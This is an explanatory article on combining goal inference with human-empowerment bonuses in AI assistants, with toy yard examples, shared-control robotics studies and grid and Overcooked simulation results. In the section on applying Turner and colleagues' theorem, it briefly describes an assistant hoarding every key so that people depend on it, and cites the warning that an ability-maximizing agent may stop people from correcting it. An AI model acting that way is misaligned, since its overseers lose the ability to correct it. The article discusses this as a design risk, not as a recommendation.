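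The two measures can disagree even when the person makes no mistakes and every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations of this kind. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the measures agreed on which of two situations was better about 79% of the time. The researchers note that the setup favored agreement because it contained no outcomes irrelevant to the person's goals.

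Individual power also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If the list treats the kitchen as one goal but divides the garden into ten, access to the garden counts for up to ten times as much inside the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem and offer an alternative that makes every possible state a goal. This removes the need for a separate list, but then every setting of an irrelevant switch counts as a goal.

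### What the assistant has to know

Each measure requires different information:

| Measure | The world | The person's behavior | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | Probability of each outcome after each action sequence | Which actions are available | None |
| Count of end states | A simulator in which chance plays little part | Which actions are available | None |
| Variance proxy | A simulator with similar noise everywhere | Which actions are available | None |
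| Effective empowerment | Records of what followed each action | What people actually do | None, but the link to reward assumes a uniform spread |
| Individual power | Probability of each next state | How the person would pursue each goal | A full list |

These differences matter for a hybrid because the bonus is meant to help when goal inference fails. Individual power and goal inference both need a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. If they share a list that leaves out exit C, goal inference assigns C no probability and individual power gives no credit for making it reachable. Heitzig and Potham reduce this risk by requiring the list to cover every possible state, and they suggest using general data about human goals instead of guesses about one individual. An error in the model of behavior could still affect both goal inference and the bonus.

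Effective empowerment doesn't need a list of goals, but it can undervalue an exit that people have never been able to use, because there is no record of them using it. Capacity and its approximations don't need a list of goals either, and they avoid this problem. But in the door example, an assistant that used capacity or an approximation of it without realizing that door A was too small for the person would count that door as a useful exit.

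## How can goal inference and empowerment be put into one objective?

An assistant that has probabilities for a person's goals and a measure of their empowerment still needs a rule for using both to choose actions. The yard example can show how different rules behave. Clearing only the exit to A is worth p, the probability that the person wants A, and clearing both exits is worth 0.8. An assistant without a bonus therefore commits to A once p passes 0.8, which happens after two steps.

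The simplest way to measure empowerment in the yard is to count the exits the person can leave by. If the assistant clears both, the person has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment, and if it clears only one, the person has a single outcome, or 0 bits. All the yard results below are calculated from these invented numbers.

### A fixed bonus

One rule adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a constant c, to the assistant's other rewards:

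score = task reward + c × empowerment

Du and colleagues published this form. Their task reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, but not the person's goal. A designer would have to add the expected goal value to the task reward to turn this form into a hybrid.

In the yard, clearing A alone would then score p, and clearing both would score 0.8 + c. If c is 0.15, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the assistant commits after three steps. If c is above 0.2, the assistant never commits, even when it is certain that the person wants A, because the bonus doesn't shrink as evidence comes in.

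Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, studied a similar sum for a single agent, where the reward is known and the empowerment is the agent's own. They multiplied reward by 10 and empowerment by 0.1, values they chose after trial runs with two simulated machines. Empowerment sped up early learning in several tasks but didn't always help. They explain that the two terms can conflict, because a state can have high reward and low empowerment. In one of their grid worlds, for example, reaching the goal ended the run, so the goal had low empowerment. They thought the most promising direction for future research was to change the balance between the two terms over time.

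### A weight that changes with uncertainty

A weighted sum can make the bonus fade:

score = (1 − w) × expected goal value + w × empowerment

The mixing weight w is higher when the assistant is less sure of the goal. On its own, the first term is essentially the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use in CLIPS. The full formula, with a weight that depends on the goal posterior, is an illustration, not a published design.

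With two goals, a simple choice is to set w equal to the posterior entropy in bits. With more goals, entropy can exceed 1, so the designer would have to rescale it. The scores in the yard are then:

| Steps towards A | Probability of A | w | Clear both | Clear A only | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Both |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.96 | 0.14 | Both |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.89 | 0.48 | Both |
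| 3 | 0.964 | 0.222 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Both |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.095 | 0.82 | 0.89 | A only |

After two steps, for example, clearing both exits scores 0.531 × 0.8 + 0.469 × 1 = 0.89. Clearing A alone scores 0.531 × 0.9 = 0.48, because it gets no bonus. At a probability of 0.99, w is 0.081, so clearing both scores 0.82 and clearing A alone scores 0.91. The assistant commits once the probability passes a threshold just under 0.98, which happens after four steps instead of two.

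This caution lowers the expected goal value by about 0.16, since after three steps it is 0.964 for clearing A alone and 0.8 for clearing both. Clearing both is better only if the assistant is badly overconfident and the true probability of A is below 0.8.

The bonus can also lead the assistant to help with a goal it hasn't considered. Suppose the assistant could also clear a third exit, to C, but clearing all three would take so long that it would be worth only 0.5 to a person who wants A or B. Three exits give the person log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant considers only A and B as goals, the weighted sum is highest for clearing all three exits at first and after each of the first two steps, for clearing A and B after the third step, and for clearing A alone after the fourth. If the assistant acts early, it therefore helps a person who wants C, but a person who wants A or B gets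 help more slowly than they could have.

### A hard switch

A designer could instead use one objective at a time:

- If no goal's probability has reached the commitment threshold, choose the action that gives the person the most empowerment.
- Otherwise, choose the action that is best for the likeliest goal.

In the yard with three exits, an assistant that switches from empowerment to the inferred goal at a probability of 0.95 clears all three exits until the person's third step and only A after that. It never clears just A and B. When the probability of A is 0.94, it still picks an action with a goal value of 0.5 over one with a goal value of 0.94, because it ignores goal value below the threshold.

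A switch can also be unstable. If the person takes three steps towards A and then one towards B, the probability of A falls from 0.964 to 0.90, and the assistant goes back to clearing every exit. A lower threshold for abandoning a goal than for committing to it would reduce this problem, but the assistant would then correct mistakes more slowly.

This switch is also an illustration, though it resembles Du and colleagues' untested idea for stuck runs. The coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues uses a cutoff to determine how much code it writes, but does not switch to pursuing an inferred goal when the cutoff is crossed. They trained it on the longest completions whose cumulative likelihood, as judged by a language model, stayed above a threshold. If each piece of text were 90% likely and the threshold were 70%, the completion would be three pieces long, because 0.9³ is about 0.73 and 0.9⁴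 is about 0.66.

### A constraint

Another option is to maximize one quantity while keeping the other above a minimum:

maximize empowerment, subject to expected goal value ≥ minimum

*Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, presents this form for a single agent that has a known goal and maximizes its own empowerment. An assistant that is unsure of the goal needs a carefully chosen minimum. If the minimum in the yard is 0.8 or less, clearing both exits always qualifies and gives the most empowerment, so the assistant never commits. If the minimum is 0.9, no action qualifies until the assistant is at least 90% sure of one goal.

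A minimum set relative to the best available action works better. If the assistant may choose actions whose expected goal value is at most 0.15 below that of the best one, it can clear both exits until the probability of A passes 0.95. It therefore commits after three steps.

The constraint can also be reversed, so that the assistant maximizes expected goal value while keeping empowerment at or above a minimum. If the minimum is 1 bit, the assistant always clears both exits. If it is zero, the constraint has no effect. To make the bonus fade, the designer would have to lower the minimum as the goal becomes clearer.

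Heitzig and Potham mention a related option, in which a robot optimizes something else but must not let long-term human power fall over time or drop below its starting level. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. In the yard it would be too easy to satisfy, because the person starts with no way out and clearing A alone doesn't reduce their power.

### A flattened posterior

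An assistant can become more cautious without measuring empowerment at all, by making its goal probabilities more even before it calculates expected value:

flattened probability ∝ (original probability)^k

The exponent k is between 0 and 1, and the assistant rescales the results to add up to one. When k is 1, this is ordinary goal inference. When k is 0, every goal on the list counts equally, so the assistant ignores what it has learned about the person.

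With k = ½, the assistant uses the square root of the odds of A over B. After two steps, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, which lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.75, so the assistant still clears both exits. It commits when the flattened probability reaches 0.8, which requires original odds of 16 to 1, or an original probability of about 0.94. This happens after three steps.

This exact formula is an illustration, but Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar at the end of their paper. They would weight the goals in their measure of individual power by the robot's belief about the person, which it updates over time. A designer could then move the robot between pure empowerment and pure assistance by adjusting how quickly it learns and unlearns. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this.

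Flattening the probabilities of the listed goals protects against overconfidence about them, but it can't help if the person's goal is missing from the list, because that goal has no probability to raise. An empowerment bonus can also protect against an incomplete list.

### Bits and goal value have no common scale

The fixed bonus and the weighted sum both add bits to goal value, but nothing determines how much goal value one bit is worth. In the yard, 1 bit counts as much as reaching the goal, but only because of the arbitrary choice to score goals from 0 to 1 and measure empowerment in bits.

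Changing either scale changes what the assistant does. The following thresholds are for the original yard with two exits, and w is still the posterior entropy in bits:

| Goal value | Empowerment | Commitment threshold | Steps before committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Bits | 0.82 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | Nats | 0.97 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | Bits | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0 to 0.1 | Bits | 0.998 | 6 |

Every row has the same person, exits and evidence. Without a bonus, multiplying every goal value by 100 would not change the ranking of the actions.

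The threshold also depends on how the designer counts outcomes. If staying in the yard counts as an outcome, clearing one exit gives the person 1 bit and clearing both gives 1.58 bits. The advantage of clearing both then falls from 1 bit to 0.58 bits, and the threshold falls to about 0.965.

In practice, designers often choose the weight c on the empowerment bonus by trial and error. For their lander copilot, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. That value applies only to their setup. Their proxy for empowerment is a variance, so measuring the lander's position in units half as long would make the bonus four times as large for the same c.

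The hard switch, the constraint and the flattened posterior avoid this problem because they never add bits to goal value. The switch and the first form of the constraint use empowerment only to rank actions, so they work the same way in bits or nats. The designer still has to decide how much goal value to risk to keep options open, but can state this as a probability or an acceptable loss, which is easier to interpret than an amount of goal value per bit.

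### Ways to normalize the two terms

A first step is to limit how large each term can get. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses a similar sum, which subtracts a penalty for an AI system's impact on the world from its goal value. The paper recommends capping goal value so that a huge gain can't outweigh the penalty for a huge impact. Leibfried and colleagues capped the other term, the empowerment bonus, at 20 in one of their methods. Limits stop one term from overwhelming the other, but they don't establish how much goal value a bit of empowerment is worth.

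The designer could also divide empowerment by its largest possible value. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that empowerment can't exceed the number of steps times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For a person with five possible moves who looks ten steps ahead, the maximum is about 23 bits. Dividing by it shrinks the advantage of clearing both exits to 0.043 and lowers the commitment threshold to about 0.86, so the assistant commits after two steps, as it would with no bonus. Looking twenty steps ahead would halve the bonus, even in the same yard. This method assumes the theoretical maximum is a sensible benchmark, but empowerment in most real situations may be far below it.

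The number of goals could also serve as a benchmark. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a person pursuing one of N goals needs at most log2 N bits of influence, however much is available. With four goals, a designer could cap empowerment at 2 bits. In their example with seven irrelevant switches, the switches give 9 bits and the open routes give 3.7. Under the cap, both would count as 2, so any positive weight on goal value would favor the routes. But the bonus would no longer be independent of the list of goals.

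To limit side effects, the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the rewards for those goals have no natural scale, because multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant leaves their meaning unchanged. One solution is to divide the penalty by what the agent could attain if it took a baseline action, such as doing nothing. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 then has no effect, but adding a constant still does, because it changes the divisor without changing the penalty. The 2019 paper proves that neither change affects the objective if the divisor is also a penalty, since penalties are based on differences between values, and constants cancel out when one value is subtracted from another.

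A hybrid assistant could similarly divide the gain in the person's empowerment by the empowerment they would have without help. Going from 1 bit to 2 would count as a 100% gain, and going from 4 bits to 5 as 25%. This assumes that proportional gains matter most. It also fails when the baseline is zero, which is the kind of situation where help is most valuable. In the yard, for example, the person can't leave at all without help.

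The assistant could also rescale each term so that the worst available action scores 0 and the best scores 1. The scores then don't depend on the units, but this treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for both terms. If the available actions ranged only from 5.00 to 5.01 bits of empowerment, that difference would count as much as the whole range of goal value. Adding one terrible option would also shrink the differences between the other options' scores.

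A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives only a minimum average reward for a given amount of effective empowerment, so it can't be used to convert one into the other exactly. The minimum grows with the square root of empowerment, which means that four times as much empowerment guarantees only twice as much reward, and a fixed amount of reward per bit couldn't reproduce this relationship.

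A more thorough solution is to measure both terms in the same units from the start. Heitzig and Potham note that goal-attainment capability has a natural range from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem of arbitrary utility scales. The assistant could use the person's average capability, weighted by the goal posterior, as the expected goal value. For the bonus, it could use the plain average over all N goals. The weighted sum then becomes a single expected value in which each goal has this probability:

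(1 − w) × posterior probability + w / N

This is another way to flatten the posterior. In the yard, setting w to the posterior entropy gives a commitment threshold of about 0.94, so the assistant commits after three steps.

Using the same units therefore removes much of what made the bonus distinctive. If both averages cover the same goals, the bonus only makes the assistant less confident in its posterior. It protects against a missing goal only if the plain average covers a broader list than the assistant uses for inference. An assistant that infers probabilities for A and B but averages capability over A, B and C would still have some reason to clear the third exit. The designer would then have to decide which goals belong on the broader list and how finely to divide them.

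## What should set the weight between them?

The yard examples used posterior entropy as the mixing weight, but other measures of confidence can give very different weights for the same evidence.

Roboticists have long faced a similar choice in shared control, where a person and a computer steer a machine together and the software must determine how far to act on its guess about the person's goal. Results from these systems can show when to trust an inferred goal, but not how well a hybrid assistant would work, because the systems have no empowerment bonus.

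### Four measures of confidence

The robot arm that Genua and colleagues built for picking items out of a box uses entropy directly as a weight. At each moment, the software looks for the movement with the lowest cost, which in simplified form is:

cost = w × distance from where the person is steering + (1 − w) × average distance from the candidate goals

The average uses the goal probabilities, and w is the posterior entropy divided by its largest possible value. This division keeps w between 0 and 1 for any number of goals, but it makes w depend on how many goals the designer lists. If the list has two equally likely goals, w is 1. If the designer had listed four more goals and the evidence had ruled them out, w would be 0.39, although the assistant would face the same choice.

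In a study with 20 people, Genua and colleagues found that users took 4.4 seconds on average to pick up an item with this entropy-based system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other methods. Users felt about equally in control with the entropy-based system and the faster alternative. That alternative knew the target in advance but didn't help until the arm was close to it, so much of the improvement probably came from helping earlier. Neither alternative used a different measure of confidence in the goal, so the study doesn't show that entropy is the best measure.

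A simpler measure is the probability of the most likely goal. The system in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) commits to a goal once this probability passes a threshold. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) instead measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals.

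Unlike these measures, the expected loss from serving the wrong goal accounts for how bad a mistake would be. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how much worse off the person would be if it served the most likely goal instead. It then multiplies each loss by that goal's probability and adds up the results.

The following cases are invented. Getting the right help is worth 1 and getting the wrong help is worth 0, except in the last case, where it is worth −20:

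| Case | Entropy (bits) | Top probability | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One exit at 50%, ten others at 5% each | 2.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Eight equally likely rooms behind one locked door | 3.00 | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two exits at 99% and 1%, with a very costly mistake | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

The assistant has the same chance of being wrong and the same expected loss in the first two cases. But setting the weight by entropy would make it more cautious in the second case, while setting it by the gap would make it less cautious.

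In the last case, the assistant is almost certain of the goal, so the first three measures all favor committing. But if clearing both exits is worth 0.8 whichever goal the person has, as in the original yard, it is only 0.20 worse than the ideal help. Clearing one exit has an expected loss of 0.21, so the assistant should still clear both.

Expected loss is the most relevant of the four measures, but it requires the assistant to know how bad each mistake would be. With that information, the assistant can calculate expected values and hedge without a bonus. All four measures also depend on the same goal posterior, so none of them can show that a goal is missing from the list. This is one reason a designer might set a minimum weight for the bonus.

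### Many goals that need the same help

The eight-room example shows how entropy can mislead. The assistant has no idea which room the person wants, so entropy is at its maximum. But unlocking the door is the best action for all eight goals, so the assistant has no reason to hold back.

A weight based on entropy could make the assistant do something useless here. Suppose it has time either to unlock the door or to clear paths to 16 flower beds the person doesn't care about. Unlocking the door gives the person access to eight places, or 3 bits of empowerment, and clearing the paths gives access to 16, or 4 bits. With the entropy-based w at 1, the weighted sum includes only empowerment, so the assistant clears the paths and leaves the person locked out. With a weight based on expected loss, w would be zero and the assistant would unlock the door.

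*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that supports using entropy to set the weight. The theorem states that the best level of assistance falls as posterior entropy rises, provided that the value of assistance follows a smooth curve with a single peak and some other conditions hold. But the proof sketch also assumes that more assistance becomes worthwhile as the probabilities concentrate on fewer goals, which isn't always true.

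For example, suppose the best level of assistance is 0.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal B, and the loss from a wrong level grows with the square of the error. The best level under uncertainty is then the average of the two, weighted by each goal's probability. It is 0.26 when A has a probability of 90% and 0.5 when the goals are equally likely, so in this case the best level rises with entropy.

A second result in the same paper fits the locked door better. Farhadi and colleagues show that the benefit of using all the goal probabilities, instead of just the most likely goal, grows with the square of the differences between the goals' best levels of assistance. If every goal has the same best level, there is no benefit, so uncertainty matters only to the extent that different goals need different levels of assistance.

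Their own system, BRACE, trains a neural network to set the level of assistance from the full goal posterior and the surroundings, such as nearby obstacles, rather than using a fixed formula for the weight. They report a 6.3% higher success rate than earlier methods. Learning the weight avoids having to choose one measure of confidence, but the training relies on simulated users, so the weight could be wrong for people who behave differently.

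### When strong assistance pays off

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe shared control as a weighted average of two commands:

robot's action = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's prediction

The prediction is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has inferred. The arbitration function sets α, which is 0 when the person has full control and 1 when the robot does. Many earlier systems fit this description. Some raised α gradually, and others switched it from 0 to 1 when the robot came close to an object.

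Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, report an experiment on how strongly a robot should assist. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own arms, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the robot had the correct target. In the other half, it predicted whichever object was closer, so its prediction was wrong until the student clearly moved towards the farther one. Some objects were easy to reach, and others were at the limit of what the interface allowed.

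Each student tried two arbitration functions. In the timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but stopped at a maximum below 1. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The measure of confidence was not a probability. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short paper on the same experiment, give it as:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

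Here d is the distance from the person's arm to the predicted target, and D is a fixed distance beyond which confidence is zero. The robot could therefore become confident of the wrong object just because the student's arm passed near it.

The best mode depended on whether the prediction was right and how hard the task was:

- When the robot was wrong, the timid mode was faster and the students preferred it.
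- When the robot was right and the task was hard, the aggressive mode was faster for every student.
- When the robot was right and the task was easy, the two modes took about the same time. Half of the students preferred each mode, and some of those who chose the timid one said they felt more in control.

Overall, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer, but this average depends on the robot being wrong in half of the tasks. Dragan and colleagues estimated that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. At that rate, the robot makes about five right predictions for every wrong one, so a wrong prediction must have added about five times as much time as a right one saved.

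The 16% figure amounts to a commitment threshold of 84%, like the 80% threshold in the yard. It comes from eight people using one robot, so another system could have a very different threshold. The experiment also didn't compare entropy with other measures of confidence. But it shows why a designer needs to know how serious mistakes are as well as how likely they are.

Dragan and colleagues concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction, its ability to do the task, the person's ability to do it, and the person's preferences. Even when the person's goal is clear, the robot may therefore need to leave the task to them. More recent systems use some of these factors. For example, *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) combines confidence in the inferred goal with confidence that the robot can carry out the movement.

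Strong assistance can also make it harder to learn what the person wants. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) point out in *Assistive Teleoperation* that when an aggressive robot pursues the wrong goal, the person's movements become partly a reaction to the robot. Those movements are then less useful for learning how the person normally pursues a goal.

### How soon the assistant will learn the goal

The measures discussed so far describe what the assistant knows now. But an assistant that will soon learn the goal has more reason to wait than one that may never learn it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a weight from this difference.

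In their model, the assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal. At every step, there is a fixed probability p that the person reveals the true goal, and the assistant then serves that goal as well as it can. They proved that the best behavior before the goal is revealed is to maximize the following score, added up over time:

score of a state = (1 − p) × mean reward + p × mean optimal value

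Mean reward is the immediate reward for being in the state, averaged over the possible goals. Mean optimal value is how much reward the assistant could get from that state onwards if it knew the goal, averaged over the same goals. If γ is the original discount factor, the discount factor for this score is (1 − p) × γ.

The proof has two cases for each future state. If the goal is still unknown when the assistant gets there, the assistant can expect only the mean reward. If the person reveals the goal at that point, the assistant can expect the mean optimal value. The goal is still unknown after i steps with probability (1 − p)^i, and the person reveals it at exactly step i with probability (1 − p)^(i−1) × p. Taking the common factor (1 − p)^(i−1) out of both leaves weights of 1 − p and p, and that factor combines with γ to give the new discount.

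This has the same form as the hybrid assistant's weighted sum, with w equal to p. Both terms are in units of reward, so it avoids adding bits to goal value. It also turns a hard problem of planning under uncertainty into an ordinary planning problem that computers can solve efficiently.

In an invented example, a robot is in the hallway of a building with several rooms, and γ is 0.9. The person wants the robot in one particular room. Each step it spends there is worth 1, and each step elsewhere is worth 0. The robot can enter any room in one step but can't leave it afterward. It can either enter the most likely room now, which is right with probability q, or stay in the hallway until the person tells it where to go.

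Being in the right room forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. If the robot is in the hallway when it learns the goal, it needs one step to get to the room, so its optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The scores are therefore:

- Hallway: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 9 = 9p
- Likeliest room: (1 − p) × q + p × 10q = q × (1 + 9p)

Staying in the hallway is better only if q is below 9p / (1 + 9p). This threshold depends heavily on how soon the robot can expect to learn the goal:

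| p | Average wait (steps) | The robot should wait if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.08 |

With two equally likely rooms, entropy is 1 bit in every row. But the robot should wait when p is 0.5 and pick a room when p is 0.1, even though its pick has a 50% chance of being wrong. When learning is slow, the time lost by waiting outweighs the risk of choosing badly.

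The threshold also depends on whether the robot can undo its choice. If it could return to the hallway in one step, it should wait only if q is below 0.31 when p is 0.5, or below 0.08 when p is 0.1. With two rooms, the more likely room always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the robot should never wait at either value of p.

The weight p stays fixed, and the assistant's uncertainty affects the score through the averages. When one goal is nearly certain, mean optimal value is almost the same as the assistant's ability to serve that goal, so the assistant gets almost no credit for keeping other options open. A bonus based on channel capacity doesn't adjust this way, so its weight has to account for how uncertain the goal is and how soon the assistant will learn it.

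A designer could estimate p from past interactions. If people take ten steps on average to make their goal clear, p is 0.1. Turner and colleagues note that a fixed p is a natural choice when the designer knows only the average wait. But the wait depends on the person and the interface. In a second experiment by Dragan and colleagues, four people learned to exaggerate their movements to show the robot which object they wanted. This raised the average score for the robot's predictions from 0.19 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 for confident and wrong to 1 for confident and right. With a simulated arm that moved like a human one, four other people raised the score from 0.21 to 0.42.

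Turner and colleagues also tested whether their model captures what people mean by avoiding side effects. In two small grid worlds, they compared an agent trained using the auxiliary-goal penalty from attainable utility preservation with one that only tried to reach a target square. After ten steps, they measured how much reward each agent had earned under a goal it had not seen in training, and how much more it could earn if it then learned that goal.

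In a world where a crate could get stuck in a corner, the cautious agent did better on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the agent could bump into a pacing person, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers were unsure why. In both worlds, it did much better when the true goal was to reach the square without causing the side effect. These results support this way of scoring agents, but they don't test p as a mixing weight, and neither world included a person whose own goals the agent could help with.

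### Applying the theorem to human empowerment

The theorem is about the assistant's ability to serve later goals, which can conflict with the person's empowerment. For example, an assistant that collected every key in a building could serve almost any request, but the person couldn't open any door without it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability may prevent people from correcting it.

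The model also assumes that the person communicates but never acts on the world. The assistant learns nothing about the goal until the person reveals it completely, and the assistant cannot affect when that happens. The true goal also has to be among those the assistant considers possible. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the probabilities of the possible goals is hard.

To apply the theorem to human empowerment, a designer would have to replace the assistant's optimal value with a measure of what the person can achieve. Goal-attainment capability is the closest match. It equals the expected discounted reward if the person gets a single reward of 1 on reaching the goal. However, several conditions would have to hold:

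- **The assistant steps back once the goal is known.** Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate capability for an assistant that behaves the same way whatever the person's goal is. In the theorem, the assistant changes its behavior as soon as it learns the goal. If it went on helping, the designer would have to calculate what the person could achieve with that help.
- **Likelier goals count for more.** The theorem requires an average of capabilities weighted by the goal posterior. Individual power isn't a plain average and gives every listed goal the same weight, so it isn't a direct substitute. Channel capacity is further away still.
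- **The person's behavior gives nothing away before the reveal.** Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that what happens reveals nothing about the goal if the person acts the same way for every goal. But people usually start moving towards what they want.
- **The assistant can't affect when it learns the goal.** This fails if it can ask a question. It also failed in the stuck runs that Du and colleagues described, where the assistant's own block kept the person from giving further evidence.

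These conditions could roughly hold for a robot that prepares a workshop overnight and gets its instructions in the morning, if it then leaves the person to do the work. They don't hold in the yard, where every step the person takes is evidence about the goal. An assistant there would have to predict how its beliefs could change with each step, and p could be only a rough estimate of how quickly they would change.

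## Which did better in simulated tasks, goal inference or empowerment?

Setting the mixing weight carefully matters only if goal inference does better under some conditions and empowerment does better under others. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations published in 2020 and 2024, which ran both kinds of assistant on the same tasks. Researchers have since built much stronger assistants but have rarely compared the two approaches.

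### A person boxed in by blocks

In the 2020 grid simulations by Du and colleagues, an assistant moves blocks for a trapped person without seeing the person's goal. The simulated person always takes the step that brings them closest to the goal. The assistant can move one block at a time into a free neighboring cell, and a trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and reported results for two starting positions. In one, the person stands in the center of the grid with a block on each of the four sides. In the other, the person stands in a corner behind two blocks.

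The goal-inferring assistant's list of candidates held either two cells including the true goal, two cells without the true goal, or every cell on the grid. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with both of their empowerment measures, the count of end states and the variance proxy, and with an assistant that was told the goal:

| Assistant | Center: success | Center: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
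|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment, count of end states | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

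With a short and correct list, an assistant using goal inference was nearly as fast as one that was told the goal. Empowerment took almost twice as many steps in the center and about 20% more in the corner. With a wrong or very long list, goal inference failed in about half of the center trials, usually because the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. It failed less often in the corner, probably because there were only two blocks to misplace. With 100 trials, the difference between 55% and 50% is too small to mean much, but both are meaningfully below 100%.

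The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look faster than it was. In the center, the assistant that considered every cell appears faster than the one with a correct list of two, although it knew less about the goal. This is probably because half of its trials failed, and those were probably the harder ones. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501 instead of 2.27. That figure depends on the time limit chosen, so it isn't a good measure of speed either. The step counts are a fair comparison only between assistants that always succeeded.

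The simulation also has features that favor empowerment. Any open cell could be the goal, and the person's main problem is being trapped, so freeing them is nearly always the right thing to do. The grid has nothing like the board of irrelevant switches described earlier. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with goal attainment in random situations, and the two measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

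The simulated person also gives the assistant very little information about their goal. A real person whose goal was under a block could point at it or try to push the block away. Du and colleagues tested lists of two cells and lists of every cell but nothing in between, so their results don't show how long a correct list can get before empowerment becomes the better choice.

### The same task with more blocks

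*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeats this test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, ten blocks fill 40% of the cells. Myers and colleagues compared their own method, which learns effective empowerment from experience, with four others:

- Du and colleagues' empowerment method
- Du and colleagues' goal inference
- a reward-inference method, which estimates what the person is trying to maximize from how they behave
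- a helper that acted at random

With two blocks, the new method eventually earned about the same reward as the older empowerment method, although it took longer to learn. With more blocks, it did much better than all the earlier methods, which failed on everything except the easiest version. The older empowerment method did worse than the random helper. Goal inference also failed, even though it had a model of how the grid worked, which the new method had to learn by trial and error.

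Empowerment's perfect success rate in the 2020 trials therefore didn't carry over to more crowded grids. Myers and colleagues argue that simulating random futures stops working well as an environment becomes more complex. They also describe the older method as measuring the variance of the final states. That was the weaker of the two measures in the 2020 trials, so the more careful count of end states might have done better.

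Their own method was also sensitive to how they estimated empowerment. When they left the assistant's own action out of the estimate, it learned less well, particularly with many blocks. Any result for empowerment depends on how it was estimated, and in these tests the choice of estimate mattered at least as much as the choice between empowerment and goal inference.

### Cooking with a simulated partner

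Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person was a program that researchers had trained to imitate human play. It prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates around. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random helper |
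|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment had the highest score in every kitchen. Its lead was clearest in Cramped Room, where the researchers averaged results over 15 training runs. In Coordination Ring they averaged over only five, and the differences were small in absolute terms.

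In Cramped Room, the random helper beat reward inference by 30 points and the older empowerment method by 64. This may be because the cooks have to pass things through a narrow space, where a helper that settles in the wrong place can block the work, while one that moves at random soon gets out of the way. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also didn't report how well the simulated cook did alone, so it's unclear whether the random helper was useful or just got in the way less than the other helpers.

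Effective empowerment beat reward inference by 52 points in Cramped Room, but reward inference did worse there than a helper that moved at random. Effective empowerment's 22-point lead over the random helper is a better indication of how much it achieved.

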